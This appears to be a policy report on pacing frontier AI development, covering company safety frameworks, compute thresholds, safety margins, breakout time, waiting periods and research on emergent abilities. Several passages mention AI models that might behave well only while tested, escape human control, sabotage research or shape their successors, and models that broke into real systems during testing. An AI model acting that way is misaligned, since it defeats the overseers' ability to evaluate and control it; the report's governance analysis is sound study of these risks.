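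One fault of the old policy was that Anthropic could not meet its higher requirements. People understood the policy to require security strong enough to keep out government-backed attackers at the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or severely restricting the use of its models. He opposed Anthropic doing either alone because he believed some competitors close behind would treat its pause as an opportunity.

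The trigger also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. Declaring a model over the line would force the company to slow down or stop at great cost, so they had a strong reason to find that the model was under the line or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky also came to doubt that there was a single line for a model to cross. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a grey zone and expects models to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused on entering this zone would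 look alarmist and persuade nobody.

The grey zone may be narrower for some abilities than for others. OpenAI needed only 25 days to settle the question of Astra's hacking ability. Testers can watch a model break into a computer system, but they can't ethically let a novice build a bioweapon to see whether a model helps. A capability rule should therefore work better for hacking than for biology.

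Version 3.0 separates the functions that the old thresholds were meant to combine. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry, reports publicly on the risk from all its models, including internal ones, and sets its own safety goals in a public roadmap. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not oblige it to stop training. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment is a strong incentive and that most of the old policy's force came from having a public goal. For example, that goal pushed many departments to work together on blocking attempts to trick the models into helping with weapons.

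TIME reported that METR feared danger could rise gradually without tripwires and never set off an alarm. Later events only partly support this. Anthropic's August pause came only after its models had broken into real systems, so the alarm came late. Its November postponement followed no incident, and Lotz reports that Amodei would extend the delay if needed. A company using its own judgement can evidently stop earlier than a tripwire would require. But it can also decide not to stop at all, and outsiders would have no agreed threshold to hold it to.

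### Judging the risk as a whole

If governments asked Karnofsky for rules that would keep the risk low, he would recommend something like drug regulation. Each developer would have to make a convincing case that its models were safe, but could choose how to make them safe. People in the pacing debate call a similar idea safety-case-based pacing. As Westover describes it, a company that wants to deploy a model must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

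The AI Futures Project had earlier described a numerical version. Several independent organisations, each with employee-level access, would estimate the risk that a company's work posed over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. It might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for eighteen months would create a combined risk of about 42% over that period. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group thinks even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve.

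Two companies with equally capable models can pose very different dangers if one watches its agents closely and guards its weights well while the other does neither. A flat ban on the capability would treat them alike, but a risk assessor could let the careful company continue. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, such as models whose reasoning people can read. Auditors could also demand that a company withdraw a particular model that had misbehaved, whereas a general slowdown would leave it running. Amodei similarly argues in his November essay that the chance of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and on how it tests them.

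### Westover's objections

Westover opposes pacing by safety case, at least for now. He asks readers to imagine a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. He thinks that even with such a box, it would be a mistake to slow down only when it predicted direct harm.

His best-known argument compares AI development to driving toward a cliff. A driver who waits until the edge to brake may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. For an AI company, braking means securing its systems, finishing safety research and reaching agreements with rivals and foreign governments, none of which it can do overnight. Nations are also unlikely to trust a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice, which shows that it is serious.

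Westover also points out that a company can create danger without deploying anything. If its security is poor, thieves can steal the algorithms it has discovered and build a dangerous model themselves. And if auditors act only on harmful deployments, a company has a reason to release less and to avoid tests in which its models might misbehave. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

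His other main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve models. He expects many dangerous models to pass and to carry a stamp of approval. Regulators could favour some companies over others, and they might also impose too long a pause, giving an adversary time to get ahead.

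This objection is strongest where the model itself might act against its developers' wishes, because a capable model could behave well only while it is being tested. The objection is weaker where the risk is misuse by customers. Anthropic published a report on how its ASL-3 protections work, and Karnofsky thinks people understand fairly well which protections are needed at that level. He is much less confident about higher levels, which are the ones Westover worries about.

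Westover would slow down first and work out how to assess risk later. As a stopgap, he suggests barring AI companies from using models less than six months old in AI research, or any model made after January 2026. He would also consider restricting research compute to a tenth of all the compute a company has at the end of 2026, or to zero. He argues that the United States can accept some delay because it leads China by several months and because much Chinese progress draws on American work.

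### Which objections reach a capability rule

Westover's objections cover Amodei's threshold proposal, which is a capability rule with a safety case attached, much like the model clause in the previous section. Some of the objections don't apply to a flat ban, which no safeguard can lift, but others apply to it more strongly.

| Objection | Flat ban on a capability | Ban until safeguards are sufficient |
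|---|---|---|
| Developers learn of the danger only after training | Applies | Applies |
| Testers look only for dangers they have thought of | Applies, since the rule names the ability | Applies, unless auditors also look at other dangers once a model is over the line |
| Assessors feel pressure to find a model under the line | Severe, since crossing it ends the project | Severe if safeguards are not ready, milder if they are |
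| A company that pauses alone loses ground | Disappears where a law binds all competitors | Disappears where a law binds all competitors |
| Braking near the edge is too late | Applies if the threshold sits close to the danger | Applies if the threshold sits close to the danger |
| Nobody knows how to show that a dangerous model is safe | Does not arise | Applies in full |
| Auditors may favour some companies | Small if a fixed score decides | Larger, since judgement decides |

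The sixth row matters most. Under a flat ban, officials need to show only that a model has the banned capability, which is often possible for hacking. Under a conditional ban, they must also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Westover complains that they have no sound way to do this. But a flat ban would be harder to pass and to tolerate, because the company would lose a model worth billions and the public would lose any benefits it could bring.

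The objection that a pause would come too late is the easiest to answer. Legislators can set the threshold well below the capability level they fear, although this would also stop some harmless models. Karnofsky's point about pressure is harder to answer. Outside testers would remove the conflict of interest inside the company, but the company would still lobby them, and a legally required pause would give it more reason to lobby than Anthropic's voluntary one did.

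### What each camp concedes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, especially when developers use it after pre-training, and that experts still have to agree on exactly how to count FLOP.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a well-run system of risk limits would be better than its own compute caps. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI systems are relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes would do more harm and AI can help with safety research. But it doubts whether governments and auditors could run a risk-based system competently and resist pressure from the companies. It also wants the government to measure models' capabilities regularly and adjust the caps in response. Westover agrees that risk assessment should help set the pace. Ideally, he writes, a competent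 body would decide at every moment how much AI research to allow, but he does not think anyone could agree on such a system or write it into law.

Karnofsky accepts that voluntary policies cannot make the risk very low by themselves and that governments cannot leave the matter to companies. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he objects to promising this in advance because he doubts anyone can specify those circumstances well. Amodei wrote in September that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

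Capability rules also need some of the tools of rival approaches. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing scheme depends on a verified account of how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A capability rule has the same weakness, since testers can examine only the models they know about.

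The two approaches may also be closer in value than the debate suggests. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on research compute with rules that limit which models a company may use for AI research, including a ban on using any model above a chosen capability level. They rate the cap as equal or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the limits on models do more in the long run. If governments would accept only one, elifland and romeo would push for whichever was more likely to be adopted.

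## Stopping short of the line with forecasts, checkpoints and safety margins

Westover argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake early. A government could follow that advice and still keep a capability threshold, by adding rules that stop a developer some distance below it. Most such rules combine test results with something a company can count, usually compute. They all leave a gap between the stopping point and the forbidden level, so they also block some models that would have been harmless and useful.

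### Compute as a filter

A regulator can't examine every model, so it must first decide which training runs deserve attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best measure for this, partly because a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

Under this scheme, a developer whose run will exceed the compute limit must notify the regulator and test the model. The results help decide which protections the model needs. In the meantime, compute can trigger precautions, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A capability rule could start the same way but require the developer to stop training if the model scores too high.

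Some regulations have used compute thresholds to trigger reporting or evaluation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal compute thresholds that its Frontier Governance Framework uses.

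When a compute ban blocks a harmless large model, the public loses the model, whereas a filter only delays it by a few weeks for testing. A regulator can therefore set a filter far lower than a ban. Missing a dangerous model is still just as serious, since nobody tests models that fall below the filter. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to address part of that problem, and Biden's order had a separate threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

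Using the filter also requires deciding which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, developers repeat it many times, and other companies often do it. Their advice is outdated because developers now do reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. A company could keep its first run just under the limit and do the rest of the training afterwards. The preamble to the EU's law avoids this by counting all the compute used to improve a model before release.

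### Testing on a schedule

A filter involves testers early, but someone still has to decide when they test. The first company safety policies mostly based the timing on effective compute. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since adopted looser rules.

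| Company | First schedule | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every 2x in effective compute, including during training | Tests of models planned for release, and of internal agents that substantially extend what its AI can do |
| Anthropic | Every 4x, and every three months | Every 4x or six months of accumulated improvements, then a published risk report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Every 6x, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress | Regular tests, with an alert level meant to trip before a model reaches the threshold |

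Testing at every fourfold increase in compute can leave most of a training run without a test. The invented company from the start trains at a steady rate for twelve weeks, so its compute quadruples between week 3 and week 12. If it tested at the end of the run and at each fourfold step before that, it would go nine weeks without a test. Testing at every doubling would add a test in week 6, while a sixfold interval would leave a gap of ten weeks.

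The schedule does even worse after the first run. The company's reinforcement learning added only 10% to its compute, so a schedule based on raw operations would not have required any tests in weeks 13 to 18, although the model crossed the hacking threshold in week 16. Effective compute is supposed to reflect such gains, but estimating how much compute the reinforcement learning was equivalent to requires measuring how much the model improved, which was the purpose of the test. Heim and Koessler make a milder version of this point, calling effective compute a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added a calendar interval, which needs no such estimate.

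A checkpoint from partway through training that has had no post-training will fail nearly any test of practical skill, however capable the model might later become. Testers therefore need to give each checkpoint a quick round of post-training first. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for fine-tuning models on the dangerous task before testing them.

The replacements have some advantages. A company that tests before release or wide internal use spends its effort on models that people will use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around risk reports, which consider protections as well as abilities and which outsiders sometimes review. As rules about training, though, the replacements are worse than what they replaced. An inspector can check, at least roughly, whether a company tested at every fourfold increase, but whether a new agent "substantially" extends the company's abilities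 is a matter of opinion, and the company is the first to judge it.

### How large the margin must be

A safety margin is the gap between the test result that triggers a stop and the capability level that the rule forbids. Its size depends on the ways a model can end up more capable than its last test suggested, and the effects of these multiply rather than add.

Suppose forecasters expect a model to reach the forbidden level at 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, and testers examine models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Better tools, prompts and fine-tuning can later improve a finished model by as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler cite estimates of five to twenty times. The tests can also underestimate a model's effective compute by a factor of two.

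Now suppose the rule stops any developer whose model tests at 10²⁷ or above, and one model tests just below it.

1. The test understated the model, which really stands at 2 × 10²⁷.
2. The developer keeps training and stops just before the next test is due, at 8 × 10²⁷.
3. Over the following months, the developer improves the finished model by a factor of five, which brings it to 4 × 10²⁸.

The model is now at the line. The three factors (4, 5 and 2) multiply to 40, so training must stop at one fortieth of the effective compute that forecasters expect a model to need to reach the line. The invented company's whole project, at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with present methods, would just fit within that limit, but its next, larger project would not.

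Multiplying the factors assumes that everything goes wrong on the same model, which usually won't happen. A model is as likely to cross the trigger early in a testing interval as late, so on average it overshoots by about a factor of two, not four. A test that errs by a factor of two may err in either direction. But developers will almost certainly try to make the fivefold improvement, so a typical model would finish about ten times above the trigger, and a margin of ten would fail about half the time. Raising the margin from ten to forty protects against bad luck.

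In its original policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer so that it would exceed the fourfold interval between tests. That left a factor of 1.5 for everything else, compared with a factor of ten in this example.

#### What the margin costs

The drawback of a safety margin is easiest to see as lost time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that better methods add another factor of three. If both trends hold, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and a fortyfold margin amounts to about 18 months of progress. People would have to do without every model that the leading companies would have built in those 18 months, including those that would have been good at medicine or programming and useless to an attacker.

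| Tests at every | Later improvement | Test error | Margin | Progress forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5x | 2x | 15x | 13 months |
| 2x | 5x | 2x | 20x | 14 months |
| 4x | 5x | 2x | 40x | 18 months |
| 6x | 5x | 2x | 60x | 20 months |
| 4x | 20x | 2x | 160x | 25 months |

Testing more often helps less than one might expect. Cutting the interval between tests from 4x to 1.5x saves about five months and requires testing the company's twelve-week run in week 8 as well as at the end. How much developers can add after the test matters more, since raising it from five to twenty loses another seven months.

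Testers can shrink the part of the safety margin that covers later improvements to the model by making those improvements first. If they give the model the best available tools and fine-tune it on the dangerous task, the test result already includes most of what a developer could add soon afterwards. The margin also depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can stop improving the model when told to, but once it publishes them, anyone can go on improving the model for years, and no fixed margin will cover those improvements.

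These methods assume that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, since a sudden jump could carry a model across the whole safety margin between one test and the next. They also assume that forecasters know roughly where the line is. If forecasters place it ten times too high, a planned 40-fold margin is really only 4-fold.

If a danger is closer than the safety margin, a rule written as a threshold for the future requires an immediate halt. For example, if a model able to do AI research by itself is a year away at the present rate, a rule with an 18-month margin would have required the stop six months ago. A government that adopted the rule today would be ordering developers to stop work on that kind of ability now.

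### Stopping a run on a forecast

A ban on runs that are reasonably forecast to cross the line would move the decision to before training starts, as an input rule does. The developer would plot its earlier models' test results against effective compute, extend the curve to the planned run, and state the uncertainty. If the chance of crossing were too high, the developer would have to shrink the run or drop it.

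The rule then depends on what chance of crossing the line counts as too high. Say forecasters think the line most likely sits at 4 × 10²⁸, with one chance in ten that it sits below 10²⁸. A company wants to train at 2 × 10²⁸. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the run has about a 26% chance of crossing. A law against runs that will *probably* cross would allow it. If the law tolerated only a one-in-ten chance, the company would have to halve the run. A limit of one in a hundred would cut it to about 3 × 10²⁷. The choice of odds moves the limit about as much as a safety margin does, and it is a political choice that engineers can't make for a government.

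Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) asked staff to forecast informally whether further training would improve a model's results before the next full round of tests, but these forecasts could not by themselves stop a run. Amodei's proposed law would come closer to a ban, because it would let the government block training. In the passages that Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model. The regulator would have no finished model to examine, so it would have to rule on a prediction.

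A company that forecasts its own model's capabilities has the most to lose from a high forecast. It might also skip the small experiments that would show it was heading for the line, then say that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the crossing. The law would need to require those experiments, have outsiders repeat the analysis, and penalise a company whose model landed far above its own forecast. The penalty would have to be heavy enough to deter unrealistically low forecasts without being too harsh on honest mistakes, which will be common unless small runs predict large ones well.

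### Breakout time

A margin can also be set directly in months, based on how long governments would need to detect a violation and respond. The 2015 nuclear deal's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have that year to act if Iran broke the deal. Arms-control specialists call the time a country would need to produce that material its breakout time.

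For AI, negotiators would first name the dangerous level, then estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach it from the best permitted model. If that time was too short, they would lower the permitted level, limit chips more tightly, or both. Suppose the best permitted model is a factor of 40 below the dangerous level. A team with only as many chips as the agreement allowed, using methods that improved threefold a year, would need about 3.4 years. If AI assistance doubled the speed of its research, so that methods improved ninefold a year, it would need 1.7 years. If it also had ten times the allowed number of chips, it would need under eight months. A low limit on models would therefore give little protection without control of chips, and strict control of chips would let governments permit a stronger model.

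A September 2026 proposal calls for two to three years of breakout time for AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone launch a biological attack. The margin is this long because estimates can be wrong. If an estimated three years turns out to be one, governments still have time to react, but if an estimated one year turns out to be four months, they may not. The proposal estimates that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the present rate of progress. Restoring the margin would therefore require reducing current capabilities, and the proposal suggests deleting the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6.

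Even that would have a limited effect, because the best models with published weights trail the leading ones by just six to eight months. If every model stronger than those disappeared, a well-resourced team working at the present pace could still reach the dangerous capability level in about one and a half to two and two-thirds years. Securing a margin of two or three years would also require limits on chips.

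AI development differs from uranium enrichment because a better model speeds up work on the next one, whereas enriching the first half of a bomb's fuel does not speed up the second half. Each step towards the line therefore takes less time than the one before. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure AI progress, so negotiators would have to guess how fast an unfamiliar team could work. They would also need a way to revise the limit whenever someone published a more efficient method, such as the expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Breakout time is still useful because it focuses negotiators on the purpose of the margin, which is to give governments time. A tenfold margin that gives them two years is better than a fortyfold margin that gives them eight months.

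### Slowing the use of new models in AI research

Because AI speeds up the final progress toward a dangerous capability level, some proposals leave training alone and restrict what a company may do with a new model. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that, for AI research, companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier. A more complicated alternative would allow only models below a chosen score on a broad index of ability. elifland and romeo call the first a lag and the second a freeze. They also distinguish rules that apply only to a company's own staff from rules that also apply to its customers, which matters if a customer is another AI laboratory.

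A freeze restricts how a company uses models that reach a set capability level. The company can still train and sell such a model, but can't use it to develop its successor. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent freeze would be feasible in a single country only if that level were fairly high.

The group sees several advantages in the nine-month rule. It delays the point when an AI can sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends. The public probably also gets each model before the company's own researchers do, which gives society time to react. And companies give up little if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so sceptics have less reason to oppose the rule.

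Amodei proposes a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, though an agency could lengthen it substantially. He presents it as a way to draw a line across a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter training data, as they have done at companies for years. At the other, a future model might build its successor, and that one the next, with no person understanding the process. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shortness of Anthropic's own 14-day trial to the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

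#### Why a 60-day wait does not cost 60 days

During the wait, a company keeps working with its previous model. If the old model makes researchers 2.5 times as fast as they would be unaided and the new one makes them three times as fast, then 60 days with the old model produce 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. The company could make up the missing 30 in ten days with the new model, so the wait delays it by ten days. If the new model made researchers six times as fast, the same wait would set the company back 35 days. Waiting periods therefore delay companies most when models improve in large steps, which is when a government would most want the delay.

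Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated this effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in all, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Their figures fit Lifland's estimates, but the agreement is weak evidence because both come from the same forecasting model. The AI Futures Project expects its cap on research compute to gain about a year.

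Olle Häggström was blunter about the 14 days. He had earlier compared frontier AI development to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and he had understood Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Amodei's new essay made him revise that figure to 85.

#### Using the wait for testing

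A wait is valuable both because it delays AI progress and because it gives testers time to finish. In the invented example, testers needed three weeks after training ended to find the forbidden hacking ability. A 60-day wait would have kept the company's researchers from using the model during that time. A 14-day wait would have ended a week before the testers reported.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, builds a rule around this. For each checkpoint it means to use, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights that changes if the weights change. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer may keep training in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking the next round of training as well,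 because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a company could improve its models by 5% at a time and claim that no single step was substantial, even though twenty such steps would make a model more than two and a half times better. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was not covered would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already doing damage.

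A rule about dates is harder to enforce than it looks. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. They would also need the verified account of chip use that Lifland considers essential to nearly every pacing scheme. And a wait would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because annawang's rule allows testing from the first day.

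## Does capability jump as models are scaled up?

The margins in the previous section fail if a model can go from harmless to forbidden within a single testing interval. In that case, a very low limit on inputs starts to look like the only safe choice, so much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on whether such jumps happen.

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether capability jumps as models are scaled up, mostly under the name "emergent abilities". An October 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested. Researchers agree that test scores sometimes jump, but disagree about whether anything sudden happens inside the model and how much warning a careful tester would get.

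### Abilities that appeared only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of scores against training compute, such an ability sits at the level of guessing over a wide range and then climbs steeply. They gathered dozens of examples from models of the early 2020s, including these:

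| Task | Model family | Compute at which scores clearly beat guessing | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 175 billion |
| Questions that invite common false answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 280 billion |
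| Whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 540 billion |

A model's parameters are its weights, so their number is a rough measure of its size. These runs were all small by current standards. The largest, PaLM, used about a three-hundredth of the compute in the invented company's plan.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported a jump in arithmetic ability. The largest model usually got three-digit sums right, while the second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, was far worse at arithmetic.

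GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the Word in Context benchmark, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google then built PaLM with much the same design and three times as many parameters, and PaLM clearly beat guessing. GPT-3 had been too small, and its developers had mistaken this for a design flaw.

Some training and prompting techniques followed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only above about 10²³ FLOP, and training small models to follow instructions made them worse at unfamiliar tasks. But other researchers soon found that instruction training helped smaller models with a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that better training data can also lower the size at which an ability appears. A regulator who saw a dangerous skill first appear at 10²⁶ FLOP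 therefore could not assume that models trained with less compute would continue to lack it.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are short fragments of text such as a syllable or a digit. Schaeffer and his co-authors supposed that the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow:

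p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so p climbs gradually towards 1. If an answer is k tokens long and the marker gives credit only when every token is right, the score is roughly p multiplied by itself k times:

accuracy ≈ p^k

If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all k tokens of an answer right with probability p^k. For a long answer, this probability stays close to zero until p is close to 1, then rises sharply. If the marker instead counts the wrong tokens, of which there are about k(1 − p), the same model improves steadily. The formula assumes tokens are independent, which isn't true, but its curves look much like the published ones.

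Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in capability come from how it is measured. They had four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing marking, performance jumped sharply on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, more often than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect this and had recorded scores of zero.

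Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers had used to document emergent abilities. More than 92% of the jumps identified there appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that checks only whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models by how much probability the models gave to the correct option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

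Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six of the BIG-Bench tasks they studied, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as model size increased, even while their test scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this could not be used to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that the paper might end worries about unpredictable abilities, and Schaeffer told it there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This should reassure a regulator much less than someone who wants to understand how models learn, because many of the harms that a capability rule targets happen only when somebody completes the whole task.

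### Fifty steps

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance of success at each one. Raising that chance to the power of 50 gives the chance that the whole attack works.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 95% | 8% | 55% | more than 99% |
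| 99% | 60% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

If a model is already good at the individual steps of a multi-step attack, a slight improvement at each step can take it from almost never completing the attack to usually completing it. Schaeffer and colleagues would be right that nothing abrupt had happened inside the model, but that would not reduce the harm to victims.

The last column matters for misuse because an attacker may be able to try many times. An attacker who tries 100 times with the weakest of these models has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries the same model ten times will see only failures 95% of the time, and may then report that the model lacks the ability.

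Smooth progress on individual steps helps a regulator whose testers score the steps as well as the outcome. A model that succeeds at 90% of the steps in an attack is a warning, even if it has never completed a whole attack. How much warning the regulator gets depends on how quickly the failure rate per step falls. If it halved with each fourfold increase in effective compute, the whole-task success rate at successive tests would be 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53%. The regulator could act partway through this rise, which would take three testing intervals. If the failure rate instead fell tenfold in one interval, whole-task success would go from 0.5% to 60% between two tests.

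The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three out of ten attempts.

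If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would mean it succeeded at about 95% of the steps it tried, and Mythos Preview's average would mean about 98%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five, and Mythos Preview nearly half. Both finished less often than that, so some steps were probably much harder than others. Step scores therefore give less warning, because a model could do well on 31 steps for a year while always failing the other one, then become able to complete the whole attack as soon as it learns that step.

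### Jumps that remain under a gentler score

Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, measuring accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and its prediction error. Performance on all three measures began to improve sharply only once the model's pre-training loss, its general error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. A developer can track that loss throughout a run, so a known threshold would be a useful warning, but someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it.

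There is also a theoretical reason to expect some real jumps. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers. A model with even one layer fewer cannot do the task, whichever metric is used. This is weaker evidence about current models, which can write out their reasoning and so pass a problem through the same layers many times.

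Chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same small model repeatedly on addition, changing only the random numbers that each run started from. Some runs learned to handle sums longer than those in training and others did not, with few results in between. The two groups remained under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring could not be the only cause. If greater scale mainly raises the odds of landing in the successful group, the average over many runs will look smooth while any single run still jumps, including a company's only run of an enormous model.

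*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a June 2026 paper, describes a similar pattern during training, in which the loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable moments. By altering a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, the researchers could make an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have. They connect this with a hypothesis that models learn thousands of small skills, each suddenly, and that the many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. If so, a smooth average would not be evidence that the one skill a regulator cares about will also arrive smoothly.

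The evidence for the scoring explanation has grown too. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) starts from a smooth law for single tokens and derives the familiar flat line followed by a steep climb. The climb is steeper for longer answers, as in the 50-step sum. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures that changed abruptly at the same moment in training, which it interprets as a sign of genuine reorganisation. Those measures included word length and vocabulary, which are far removed from dangerous capabilities.

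These studies suggest that how the tasks were scored explains a large share of the early examples of jumps, but that some jumps are real. Many of the clearest real jumps come from small models and artificial tasks, because researchers can train such models dozens of times. None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

### Gains from further training and longer thinking

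A jump between one released model and the next may have little to do with scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. It estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

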